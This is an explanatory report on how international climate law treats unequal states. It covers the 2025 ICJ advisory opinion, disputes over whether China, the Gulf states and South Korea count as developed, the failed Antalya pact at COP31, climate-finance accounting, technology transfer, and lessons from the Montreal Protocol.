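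Governments still disagreed about how to read the Paris Agreement when the International Court of Justice heard arguments about climate duties in December 2024. Argentina told the court that the 1992 annexes still determined each country's status, according to *Dynamic Differentiation and Common but Differentiated Responsibilities under the Paris Agreement*, published in the Cambridge International Law Journal. South Africa suggested that countries could label themselves. A third possibility is that status changes automatically with a country's circumstances. *Dynamic Differentiation* notes that this could happen in either direction, so a developed country that became much poorer could lose that status.

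### What the court decided

In March 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. Ninety-nine states took part in the case. The court issued its advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, on 23 July 2025. The opinion binds nobody directly, but it carries weight because the judges adopted it unanimously. They also wrote 12 separate opinions, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025*.

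In paragraph 148, the court held that a fair division of the burden must account for historical and current emissions and for each state's present capabilities and circumstances. This settled a dispute that the drafters of the 1992 convention had avoided. The treaties offered little support for this reading. Rajamani found only one decision by the parties that mentions historical responsibility, adopted at Cancún in 2010, and the court did not cite it. She thinks the mention survived only because the Mexican hosts wrote the final text and presented it to delegates as a package, a year after the failure in Copenhagen.

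However, in paragraph 160 the court declined to treat the philosophers' polluter-pays principle as part of the applicable law, because no climate treaty contains it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. A country's past emissions therefore help determine how much it should do now, but it would owe compensation only if it had broken an obligation and a court could connect the breach to the damage.

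On categories, the court sided more with the American reading. In paragraph 226 it held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. Paragraph 150 describes a spectrum from the most developed states, which have emitted a great deal since the Industrial Revolution and have the means to make large cuts, to the least developed, which have emitted very little and can do little. In between are states that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a lot and have the means to act.

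In paragraph 292, the court applies the same idea to the duty under customary law to prevent serious harm to the environment. States must exercise due diligence, which means using all the means at their disposal. Developed states must meet a higher standard, but the court held that the division between developed and developing countries cannot by itself determine the standard. The standard rises as a country's economy and capacity grow. This resembles the graduation rule that the convention lacked, but it has no threshold and nobody to apply it.

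The court also held that governments are not entirely free to set the ambition of their climate plans, and that the plans must become more demanding. Under the Paris Agreement, each plan "will" reflect a party's highest possible ambition, and the court's opinion read "will" as prescriptive. This supports Voigt and Ferreira's reading, which had looked generous on the text alone. The standard for a plan varies with a country's cumulative emissions and level of development, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

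### What the court avoided

Rajamani, who acted as counsel for Vanuatu in the case, welcomes the ruling on past emissions but thinks the court was cautious on other points. The court did not decide whether CBDR is a binding rule of law. It called CBDR a guiding principle for interpreting other rules and held that the principle creates no new obligations. It also did not say whether a country's vulnerability to climate damage should count.

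When the court explained how much care a state must take under customary law, it discussed capabilities but left out past emissions. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) likewise concludes that the court acknowledged past emissions but differentiated between states mainly by their present capability.

Suppose two countries have the same income today, but one industrialised in 1850 and the other in 1990. The Paris Agreement implies that the country that industrialised first should have the more ambitious plan, while the two might owe the same under customary law as the court explained it. The difference matters most for a rich country with high past emissions that leaves the agreement but remains bound by customary law.

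The court also gave no method for turning these factors into numbers, as an essay published by Columbia Law School points out. It held that each state's total contribution to emissions can be determined scientifically, and that states must cooperate either to reach concrete targets or to agree on how to calculate each one's contribution. Rajamani calls this "surprisingly prescriptive yet delightfully vague". Governments tried concrete targets at Kyoto, and they have discussed methods for three decades without agreeing on one.

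Several judges wanted the court to go further. Judge Yusuf of Somalia accused it of drawing a "formalistic veil" over differences in what states had emitted. He argued that the principle should also address present and future inequities, and distinguish the states that caused the harm from those that suffer it. Vice-President Sebutinde of Uganda thought the principle should have produced additional obligations for developed countries. She also thought the court had played the principle down by equating it with equity. Judge Xue of China called common but differentiated responsibilities a general principle that applies directly as law, although Rajamani finds no real legal reasoning for this in Xue's opinion.

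Xue also objected to the category of states "in between". Using criteria from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, she counted 40 developed states, 44 least developed ones and 110 in the middle. She argued that this middle category had no legal basis in the treaties, lacked credible criteria and might shift burdens away from developed countries.

Xue is right that the group, which includes both Kenya and Qatar, is too broad to be a useful category. But this is a weak argument for keeping the old categories because, as Rajamani replies, they had no criteria either. The court also singled out states in the middle that emit a lot and have the capacity to act, rather than expecting the same of every state there.

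Judges Bhandari of India and Cleveland of the United States, by contrast, put more weight on capabilities and national circumstances than on past emissions. Their joint declaration warned that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card". India's government has relied heavily on historical responsibility in climate talks, so the judges' views did not simply follow those of their governments.

Rajamani expects the opinion to have a limited effect inside the climate talks, because each government still decides whether it is one of the states "in between" and what it should do as a result. National courts may apply more pressure, since judges can compare a country's plan with the standard in the opinion. She cites a Dutch case brought by Greenpeace and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. Such cases are most likely to affect governments that obey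 their own courts, and those may not be the governments with the weakest plans.

### China, the Gulf states and South Korea

The countries whose status causes the most argument differ widely in income and past emissions. The figures below are rounded. Output per person is for 2024, and emissions are cumulative carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry up to 2023. The last column divides those emissions by current population, a crude way to compare large and small countries.

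| | Output per person | Share of all past emissions | Past emissions per present inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $86,000 | 24% | 1,300 tonnes |
| European Union | $43,000 | 17% | 700 tonnes |
| United Arab Emirates | $50,000 | 0.3% | 500 tonnes |
| Saudi Arabia | $35,000 | 1% | 500 tonnes |
| South Korea | $36,000 | 1% | 400 tonnes |
| China | $13,000 | 15% | 200 tonnes |
| India | $2,700 | 3.5% | under 50 tonnes |
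| World | $14,000 | 100% | 200 tonnes |

South Korea is the easiest case. It is richer than Portugal and Greece, which have been in both annexes since 1992. It joined the OECD in 1996, and the UN Conference on Trade and Development moved it to its group of developed countries in 2021. If governments wrote the 1992 lists today by the same method, South Korea would probably be in both. The main argument against including it is that it industrialised late and produced only about 1% of past emissions. But that share is small partly because its population is small, and its past emissions per inhabitant are about twice the world average.

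The Gulf states also have high incomes and high emissions per person, so both capability and responsibility favour treating them as developed. Their best counter-argument is that their wealth comes from oil and gas, which the rest of the world is trying to stop buying. The 1992 convention recognises that economies dependent on fossil fuels have special needs. That may justify giving them more time to change their economies, but it does not show that they lack money now. Emissions accounts also favour exporters, because they count the carbon dioxide from Saudi oil burned in Germany as Germany's.

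China is the hardest case because the answer depends on whether one looks at the whole country or the average person in it. China has produced 15% of all past emissions, nearly as much as the European Union, and produces almost a third of current ones. Its emissions per person are now higher than the EU's. More than four-fifths of China's total came after 1990, while most American emissions came earlier. If responsibility starts in 1990, the date that Caney and the Greenhouse Development Rights framework use, China has the largest total of any country.

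China's output per person, however, is less than a third of the EU's, and its 2024 income was just below the World Bank's threshold for high-income countries. Its past emissions per person are close to the world average. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Climate Protection and the Global North South Divide* reports that Judge Xue also said rich countries had moved some of their most polluting production to developing ones, and that equity requires taking this into account. The point is fair, but counting emissions where goods are consumed would lower China's annual figure by only about a tenth in recent years, and by about a fifth at the peak of its export boom in the 2000s.

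China is near the world average in both income and past emissions per person, so neither "developed" nor "developing" describes it well. The court's idea of a spectrum fits better. China can reasonably be expected to do much more per person than India and somewhat less than Germany. Because China is so large, even that moderate standard would require very large cuts in emissions.

The "developed country" label now matters less for emissions than it did under Kyoto. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have set targets to reduce their total emissions. In September 2025 China promised to cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute cut. All three did so without accepting the label. Accepting it would mainly add a binding duty to pay, so a rich developing country has good reason to refuse it even when it is willing to cut emissions.

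### The United States is leaving

The United States is a developed country by any of these measures, but it has left the Paris Agreement and has begun to leave the convention. Its first withdrawal from the agreement took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined under President Biden three months later. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

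Earlier that month, Trump had also ordered the government to withdraw from the 1992 convention. Under Article 25, withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives a country's formal notice, so the United States cannot leave before January 2027. As of early December 2026, it is still a party and is listed in both annexes.

Leaving the convention would be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, but American lawyers disagree on whether rejoining would require another Senate vote.

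Bookman (2025) notes that a country that withdraws from the agreement is still responsible under international law for climate harm, because the court also based states' duties on customary law and human rights law. The court added that a state outside the treaties can meet its customary duties by cooperating as fully as a member would. If it does not, it has to show that its policies meet those duties in some other way.

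Enforcing this against the United States would be difficult because it stopped accepting the court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s. Another country would need some other legal basis to sue. The court also did not say how customary law applies to past emissions, which helps the United States because it has emitted the most of any country.

The withdrawal weakens the case for reclassifying other countries, at least politically. China and Saudi Arabia can ask why they should accept the duties of developed countries when the richest large economy has given them up. That argument is effective in a negotiation that works by consensus, even though the withdrawal does not reduce what either country can afford.

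### What happened at Antalya

COP31, the annual climate conference, took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Australia ran the negotiations, and the conference was presided over by Turkey, which has long wanted to leave Annex I. The two countries proposed a general political text, the Antalya Pact. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting it.

*COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the final draft kept the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and called for deep and rapid emissions cuts. The draft also aimed to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035, but it did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels, which all governments had called for at Dubai in 2023.

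The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama and others rejected the draft because they thought it was an inadequate response to a worsening crisis, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) adds that several countries especially vulnerable to climate change joined them. By this account, the pact failed because it left out the main cause of warming.

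In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, the same campaign group as Raman, and rely on unnamed sources for what happened in closed meetings. By their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact referred to the transition. One source said EU ministers used a "threatening tone" with a developing country. Many developing countries were ready to accept the final draft, although they thought it offered too little money and already favoured the EU's priorities.

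The two accounts agree that the last draft left out fossil fuels and that the EU and its allies refused it, but they differ on who should have given way. The text the EU wanted would probably have failed too, because other countries had warned the presidency that they would block it. These countries objected in particular to a "roadmap" for the transition, a voluntary initiative that Brazil had started as host of the previous conference. They argued that a decision by all parties should not include a plan that only some had chosen to support.

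The division over money and trade was largely between rich and poor countries. Developing countries complained about slow progress on climate finance and the lack of a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation. Many also objected to the EU's carbon border charge, which makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from producing them.

Developing countries were split on fossil fuels. Panama, Fiji and some other small islands and least developed countries sided with the EU. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, the Arab Group and the African Group opposed them, as did other islands and least developed countries. According to Chatterjee and Kung, Grupo Sur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil, also opposed them, even though the roadmap was Brazil's idea.

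Nobody seems to know how many countries were on each side. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, while Chatterjee and Kung counted more than 100 developing countries in the blocs that did not. The convention has only 198 parties, so the two figures cannot both be right. The error likely comes from blocs whose members disagree, since each side could count the whole bloc as its own.

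Income explains little of this split. The opponents included Qatar, which is very rich, and Niger, which is very poor. Oil exporters stood to lose sales, and some African governments hope to develop their own gas. One delegate from a developing country called the EU hypocritical for buying African gas while calling for an end to fossil fuels. Reclassifying the Gulf states and China as developed would not have saved the pact, because they would have had the same reasons to oppose the roadmap.

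The conference adopted decisions on several narrower subjects, including adaptation plans and help for workers affected by the move to clean energy. But governments could not agree on guidance about the features of national climate plans, which might have made those plans easier to compare. Under the rules of procedure, that item automatically goes on the next conference's agenda.

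## Were the promised money and technology delivered?

The 1992 convention made developing countries' efforts depend on money and technology from richer ones, but it set no amount. At Copenhagen in 2009, the richer countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change.

Developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, and by their own count they first did so in 2022. Many developing countries and aid charities dispute that count because it includes private investment and loans that must be repaid. Clean technology has spread more readily than the money, mostly because Chinese factories made it cheap.

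### From $100 billion to $300 billion

The OECD has tracked the promise since 2015 at the donors' request. It counted $83 billion in 2020, $90 billion in 2021, $116 billion in 2022, $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Governments extended the promise to 2025, but the OECD will not have figures for that year before 2027.

The shortfall for 2020 and 2021 was about $27 billion, and later surpluses more than covered it. But the promise made no allowance for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 46% between 2009, when governments made the promise, and 2024, so even the record total was worth slightly less than $100 billion in 2009 dollars.

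| Where and when | Promise | Due | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | $100 billion a year | 2020 | First met in 2022 |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Double the 2019 level of adaptation finance, to about $40 billion a year | 2025 | $34.7 billion in 2024 |
| Baku, 2024 | $300 billion a year, with developed countries taking the lead | 2035 | $136.7 billion in 2024, by the OECD's narrower count |
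| Baku, 2024 | $1.3 trillion a year from all sources | 2035 | First official review due in 2028 |
| Belém, 2025 | At least triple adaptation finance | 2035 | No agreed starting figure |

At the climate talks in Baku, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year. The deal only called on "all actors" to work toward that amount, so no particular party is obliged to provide it. India's delegate called the deal an optical illusion.

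Since then the outlook has worsened. Donors usually announce several years of spending in advance, and most of those pledges ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated that developed countries' pledges of public money had fallen from about $42 billion a year to less than $12 billion. Britain was the only major donor with a new multi-year pledge, and nobody expected one from the United States. The fall in pledges does not mean that spending has fallen by 70%, because Germany, France and Japan had not said what they would spend. But developing countries cannot plan projects such as sea walls around money that donors have not announced.

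Adaptation has always received the smaller share, about a quarter of the 2024 total. The UN Environment Programme estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, according to allAfrica's *COP 31 Draft Puts 120 Billion Adaptation Finance Target On The Table* (2026). At Belém they wanted a target of $120 billion a year by 2030, but got a target of tripling adaptation finance by 2035, with no starting figure. The target would be $120 billion if the starting figure is the Glasgow goal of $40 billion, or $104 billion if it is the amount the OECD counted in 2024.

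A draft at Antalya would have set a target for adaptation finance of $120 billion or more by 2035, with interim milestones. Hong (2026) reports in *Parties clash over adaptation finance* that the G77 and China argued that countries could not plan around a goal without a baseline, while developed countries proposed having no text on adaptation finance. The conference ended without a decision on the target. According to Lee (2026), in *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*, the Adaptation Fund, a small UN fund that makes grants for adaptation projects, had received only about $50 million in new pledges at the conference by 17 November. Its target for the year is $300 million, which it had missed three years in a row.

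### One loan, two figures

Suppose a donor lends a country $100 million for ten years at 2% interest. The country pays $2 million a year in interest and repays the $100 million at the end. The OECD's climate finance total counts the loan as the full $100 million.

The grant equivalent measures only the part of the loan that amounts to a gift. It is the amount lent minus what the repayments are worth today, calculated with an interest rate that represents the normal cost of borrowing. At 5%, the ten interest payments are worth $15.4 million today and the final repayment is worth $61.4 million, for a total of $76.8 million. The borrower receives $100 million, so the gift is about $23 million. If the loan itself charged 5% interest, there would be no gift, but the face value would still be $100 million.

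If a private bank lends $40 million to the same project because of the public loan, the OECD adds that amount as "mobilised" finance. The project then counts as $140 million, while the grant equivalent is still $23 million.

Oxfam, the aid charity, estimated that climate finance in 2022 was really worth between $28 billion and $35 billion, compared with the OECD's figure of $116 billion. Loans explain much of the gap, since they made up almost two-thirds of public climate finance. But Oxfam also leaves out private money and counts only part of the cost of projects with climate as a secondary aim, so interest and repayments don't account for the whole difference.

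Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. Face value measures how much capital reached climate projects, which is useful for a project like a wind farm that can repay its loan by selling electricity. The grant equivalent measures what the donor gave up. This is closer to the 1992 duty to meet the "agreed full incremental costs" of cleaner choices, since a country that repays a loan at the market interest rate has met those costs itself. It also suits adaptation better, because a flood wall earns no income to repay a loan.

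The grant equivalent also has a weakness, because it depends on the interest rate chosen for comparison. At 9%, the gift in the example rises from $23 million to $45 million. The OECD has reported development aid in grant equivalents since 2018, and it uses 9% for the poorest countries. Oddly, it still reports climate loans at face value.

The Antalya draft would have asked the convention's finance committee to use Oxfam's method and calculate the baseline for adaptation in grant equivalents. If donors also had to meet the target in grant equivalents, $120 billion of loans like the one in the example would count as only $28 billion.

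Private money makes up a growing share of climate finance. In 2024 it rose by a third to $30.5 billion while public money fell slightly to $101.6 billion, so private investment accounted for all of that year's increase, according to an AFP report in eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. Donors are entitled to count private money because the Copenhagen promise allowed for it. But nobody can observe whether an investor would have built a solar farm without public help, and credits from the Clean Development Mechanism had the same problem. Private investors also prefer places where they can expect a return. Low-income countries received only 7% of the 2024 total, as Down To Earth reports in *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*.

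Some of the public money was existing aid relabelled as climate finance. The convention required "new and additional" funds, but governments never agreed on what they should be additional to. A donor can move $50 million from a school programme to irrigation and report all of it as climate finance. In 2023 Britain began counting a fixed share of its humanitarian aid to climate-vulnerable countries as climate finance, among other changes. Its aid watchdog calculated that the new rules added about £1.7 billion towards a target of £11.6 billion without any extra spending. The same year, Reuters found that Japan had reported a loan for a coal plant in Bangladesh as climate finance, and that Italy had reported its support for a chain of chocolate and ice-cream shops in Asia. These cases show that the rules are loose, but not how much of the total would count under stricter ones.

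### Who should contribute?

Annex II, the convention's list of countries that must pay, now includes 23 countries and the European Union. Other countries give voluntarily. Developed countries have tried for a decade to widen the group, and they have a reasonable case on ability to pay, since Qatar and Singapore are richer than most Annex II countries.

Developing countries reply that the existing donors have not paid what they owe, and fear that new contributors would replace the old ones instead of adding to them. The American withdrawal gives them some reason for this fear, because the other donors must now either make up the difference or find someone else to do it.

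The Baku decision invites developing countries to contribute but does not give them the legal status of donors. It also lets governments count all climate lending by the multilateral development banks, including the share backed by developing countries' capital. The OECD excludes that share when it tracks the $100 billion goal, so part of the apparent rise to $300 billion will come from a change in the counting rules.

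China told the Baku conference that it had provided and mobilised 177 billion yuan, about $24 billion, for other developing countries since 2016. It describes this as cooperation between developing countries and does not accept a duty to continue it. The dispute with China is therefore more about whether it owes the money and must let others check the figures than about whether it pays.

Governments had the same dispute at Antalya over a "work programme" on climate finance. Developing countries wanted it to address Article 9.1, the binding duty on developed countries, while developed countries wanted it to cover all of Article 9. Switzerland also proposed a separate strand on finding new contributors. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, calls the result a big win for developing countries. That seems generous, since they secured two more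 years of discussion under a title that mentions both Article 9.1 and "Article 9 as a whole", which lets each side keep its own interpretation.

The G77 and China made a more useful proposal that received less attention. They asked for talks on how Annex II countries should divide the bill among themselves, as Raman (2026) records in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*. Nobody split the $100 billion into national shares, so when the total fell short in 2020, each donor could blame the others, and no country had broken a promise of its own. National shares would show who had failed to pay, which is probably why donors have avoided them.

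### The loss and damage fund

Vulnerable countries also wanted money for harm that adaptation cannot prevent, such as homes lost to a flood or land lost to the sea. Governments agreed to create a fund for this in 2022 and opened it a year later in Dubai. Developed countries accepted it on condition that it involved no liability or compensation, and all contributions are voluntary.

By 13 May 2026, 27 contributors had pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund, signed agreements for $592 million and paid in $456 million, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*. Most of the pledges date from the opening of the Dubai climate summit. The fund's first call for proposals drew requests for $2.8 billion. By July, according to Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026), its board had set aside $342 million for these requests and had less than $100 million left for new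 decisions.

None of the money had reached affected communities by mid-July, according to ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026). After floods struck Nepal in late August, the board provisionally set aside another $21.6 million to test a faster procedure. Developing countries at Antalya asked for permanent rules on rapid payment. According to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026), the EU called this micromanaging the board, and New Zealand thought it was too early to give the fund guidance when the fund had not yet approved its first requests.

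### What the treaty did about technology

The convention's duty on technology was weaker than its duty on money because companies own most of the designs for turbines and batteries, and a government cannot simply hand them over. It can instead pay for licences, subsidise sales or change patent law.

At Cancún in 2010 governments set up the Technology Mechanism, which consists of a committee that gives policy advice and a Climate Technology Centre that answers requests. If a government wants to know whether its hospitals could run on solar power, for example, a national office sends the request to the centre, whose staff design a project and hire an institute or company from its network to carry it out. The centre has normally limited each project to about $250,000, which is enough for a feasibility study or a set of technical standards but not for many solar panels. At Antalya governments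 adopted seven decisions on technology, and Chatterjee and Kung thought the most significant was the choice of the centre's host, which suggests that the treaty deals with technology on a small scale.

Carbon credits probably brought more equipment to developing countries, although the Clean Development Mechanism did not require projects to transfer technology. A 2008 study by the economists Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière found that 43% of the 644 projects it examined involved equipment or know-how from abroad. The study relied on developers' own project documents, and developers had reason to make their projects sound advanced.

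### The quarrel over patents

A patent gives its owner the sole right to make or sell an invention, usually for 20 years, in each country where the owner registers it. Before Copenhagen, developing countries proposed several ways around this right. Governments could issue compulsory licences, which let a local firm make a product without the owner's consent if it pays the owner a fee. A fund could buy patents, or owners could place them in a common pool. The United States, the EU and Japan refused, arguing that companies would stop investing in research if they expected to lose control of the results. The Cancún decisions and the Paris Agreement do not mention patents.

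The dispute over patents seems to have mattered little for solar power. John Barton, an American law professor, studied solar, wind and biofuel technology in 2007 and found that the basic methods had long been out of patent. Many firms also competed to sell improved versions, which kept royalties low. Owners had registered few clean energy patents in the poorest countries, so using the technology there often infringed no patent.

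Barton was less confident about wind, where a few firms dominated. Suzlon of India and Goldwind of China got their first designs from smaller European companies because the market leaders did not want to create rivals. At least one well-known case supports the developing countries' side. In the 1990s an Indian manufacturer wanted to make a replacement for ozone-damaging refrigerants, and the owner of the technology reportedly asked for $25 million, several times what the Indian firm thought reasonable. Patents can therefore block access to a technology that only one or two companies control, which was not the case with solar panels.

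### Panels from China

Chinese companies built the country's solar industry mostly by buying production lines from equipment makers in Germany, the United States and Japan, and by recruiting engineers who had studied or worked abroad. The founder of Suntech, an early leader in the industry, had trained in Australia. Much of the early demand came from Germany, where households paid extra on their electricity bills to subsidise solar power. They were in effect paying to make panels cheaper for everyone, although no government reported this as climate finance.

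Solar panel prices fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, and China now makes more than four-fifths of the world's supply. The lower prices helped importers such as Pakistan, which bought about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, equal to more than a third of its national grid's capacity. Households and factories bought most of them to escape expensive and unreliable grid power, and no treaty body arranged the trade.

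Trade has delivered equipment far better than know-how. Pakistan can install Chinese solar panels but makes hardly any of its own, whereas the convention was meant to help countries develop technology as well as use it. Trade also does little to provide flood forecasting or drought-resistant crops for small farmers, who cannot pay enough to attract a company.

Even when panels are cheap, almost all the cost of a solar farm comes before it produces any electricity, and a developer in a poor country may pay more than twice as much interest as one in Germany. For much of the technology that cuts emissions, patents now matter less than the cost of borrowing, which donors could lower.

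### What unmet promises did to trust

Campaigners and diplomats often say that the missed deadline destroyed trust. *Der desolate Zustand der Klimafinanzierung wird die Ambitionen behindern* (2026), from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, says trust between rich and developing countries is at a new low. *Antalya did not fail over words. It failed over money* (Tshona, 2026) blames broken finance promises for the collapse of the pact. These are assertions, and Tshona's fits the record poorly. Even Chatterjee and Kung, who sympathise with developing countries, report that many of those countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance.

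Officials' responses to new promises are better evidence. At the loss and damage fund's meeting in July, the board member from South Africa objected to counting $27 million in promissory notes as money the fund already had. The French member and the World Bank both replied that such notes were as good as cash. He still doubted them because of recent trouble with such notes elsewhere, apparently meaning Britain's decision to halve its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the UN climate funds.

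The demands for baselines, milestones and national shares also seem to come from people who no longer trust a round number. But they would be sensible in any negotiation, and complaints about money are useful to governments that have other reasons to resist emission cuts. Saudi Arabia, for example, is among the firmest defenders of developed countries' duty to pay, but it would oppose a move away from oil even if they paid promptly.

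The late payment explains only part of developing countries' anger. The Baku talks were among the most bitter in years, even though the OECD had announced six months earlier, in May 2024, that donors had passed the $100 billion target. Developing countries may not have believed the figure, or they may have cared more about the much larger sums they now needed.

Many developing countries made part of their climate plans conditional on support. If the money does not come, they have no obligation to make the larger cuts, so the effect of a shortfall on emissions is easier to trace than its effect on trust.

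## How have other treaties treated unequal states?

The 1992 climate convention listed the countries with heavier duties but had no rule for adding a country as it grew richer. Other treaties handle inequality between states differently. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gives developing countries more time to comply. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. Under the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, countries are meant to share virus samples and receive vaccines in return.

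| | How it sorts states | Can a state change group? | What the group with lighter duties gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Developing countries that used little of the harmful chemicals form one group | Rarely, but each delay expires | Extra time and grants |
| NPT, 1968 | By whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 | No | It keeps its weapons |
| WTO, 1995 | Members declare themselves; the UN lists the poorest | By its own choice, or by leaving the UN list | Extra time, looser limits and technical help |
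| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | No fixed groups | Not applicable | Vaccines and medicines go where need is greatest |

### The same duty, ten years later

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed to control the chemicals that destroy it, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

To get lighter treatment under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, the protocol's rule for developing countries, a party had to be a developing country and use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. The United States used more than a kilogram per person in 1986. The protocol did not define "developing country", so the parties agreed on a list in 1989. But anyone could check the consumption limit against data, unlike the choices behind Annex I.

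A country that qualified could delay each control by ten years. Under the Ozone Secretariat's original 1987 text, its consumption could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person during the delay. This cap was so loose that it would have allowed China, with about 1.1 billion people, to use about 330,000 tonnes a year, more than the United States used in 1986. A permanent exemption on these terms could have ruined the treaty.

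The delay for developing countries had an end date, however. In London in 1990, governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, which gave developing countries until 2010. Developed countries later moved their own deadline up to 1996, but an amendment reproduced by the University of Oregon kept the ten-year delay tied to the London dates, so the gap for CFCs became 14 years.

The consumption test stopped applying in 1999, so a country that grew rich later kept its status. China, Qatar and Turkey still have it, even though Turkey is in Annex I. A few countries, such as Romania and Malta, gave it up around the time they joined the European Union. Article 5 is therefore not much better than Annex I at reclassifying countries. Its advantage is that the privilege expires. When the delay for CFCs ended in 2010, China had the same duty as the United States without anyone having to agree that it was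 now developed.

### Grants and trade limits

The extra time given to developing countries did not cover the cost of new factories, and China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. In London the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed incremental costs, a concept the climate convention later used. For example, if a refrigerator factory needed $2 million of new equipment that would save it $300,000 in running costs, the fund would pay up to $1.7 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

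The fund avoids several problems with climate finance. It gives mostly grants, so there is little dispute over how to count loans. Every three years an expert panel estimates developing countries' costs, governments negotiate a total, and each donor owes a share based on the UN's scale of membership dues. If money is missing, everyone can see who has not paid. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the fund, and neither group can outvote the other.

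A developing country can also notify the other parties that it cannot comply because it has not received enough support. Nobody can start a non-compliance procedure against it until the parties have met to consider the case. The climate convention has no such procedure for cases where support falls short.

Agreeing on the total is still difficult. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the panel estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, compared with $965 million for the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat calls the new sum adequate, although it is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate. About $335 million of it was left over from earlier years, which suggests slow spending has also been a problem.

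The protocol used trade limits to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later stop exporting to them, so a country without its own CFC factories could not stay out and keep buying. But the treaty text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), let members allow imports from a non-member if they found that it fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. The trade limits therefore targeted countries that refused to control the chemicals, whether or not they had signed.

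The effects of the fund and the trade limits are hard to separate. China and India had their own factories and large home markets, so they had less to lose from trade limits, and they joined only after the fund existed. The money probably mattered most for them, and the trade limits probably mattered most for smaller countries that depended on imports.

### Three timetables for one gas

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in the Rwandan capital, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) gives these timetables:

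| | Limits begin | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Developing countries, Group 1 | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Developing countries, Group 2 | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

Group 1 includes China and most other developing countries. Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf Arab states. Governments negotiated these groups without a formula, and income was clearly not the test, since Qatar and Pakistan have the same deadline. Group 2 countries mostly share a hot climate and growing demand for air conditioning. The amendment thus gave China and India different timetables, although the two usually defend their exemptions together in the climate talks.

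One weakness of the design is that Group 2 members can raise their later limits by using more HFC between 2024 and 2026, because their baseline depends partly on their use in those years. Their timetable may also slip. According to an industry page, *Kigali Amendment*, the parties will review whether fast growth in some sectors justifies another two years' delay.

By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries, the decline began in 2023, a year before Group 1's limits took effect. This is an encouraging start, but the schedule runs for another two decades.

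The US Senate consented to the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, even though China had more time to comply. Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the amendment set a schedule for China, and American chemical companies expected to profit from selling substitutes. Senators still objected to the different treatment, and voted 96 to 0 to declare that China should not count as a developing country.

### Results, and why ozone was easier

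According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026) reports that the ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Weather affects the size of the hole, so one good year means little, but the fall in the chemicals is strong evidence that the Montreal Protocol worked.

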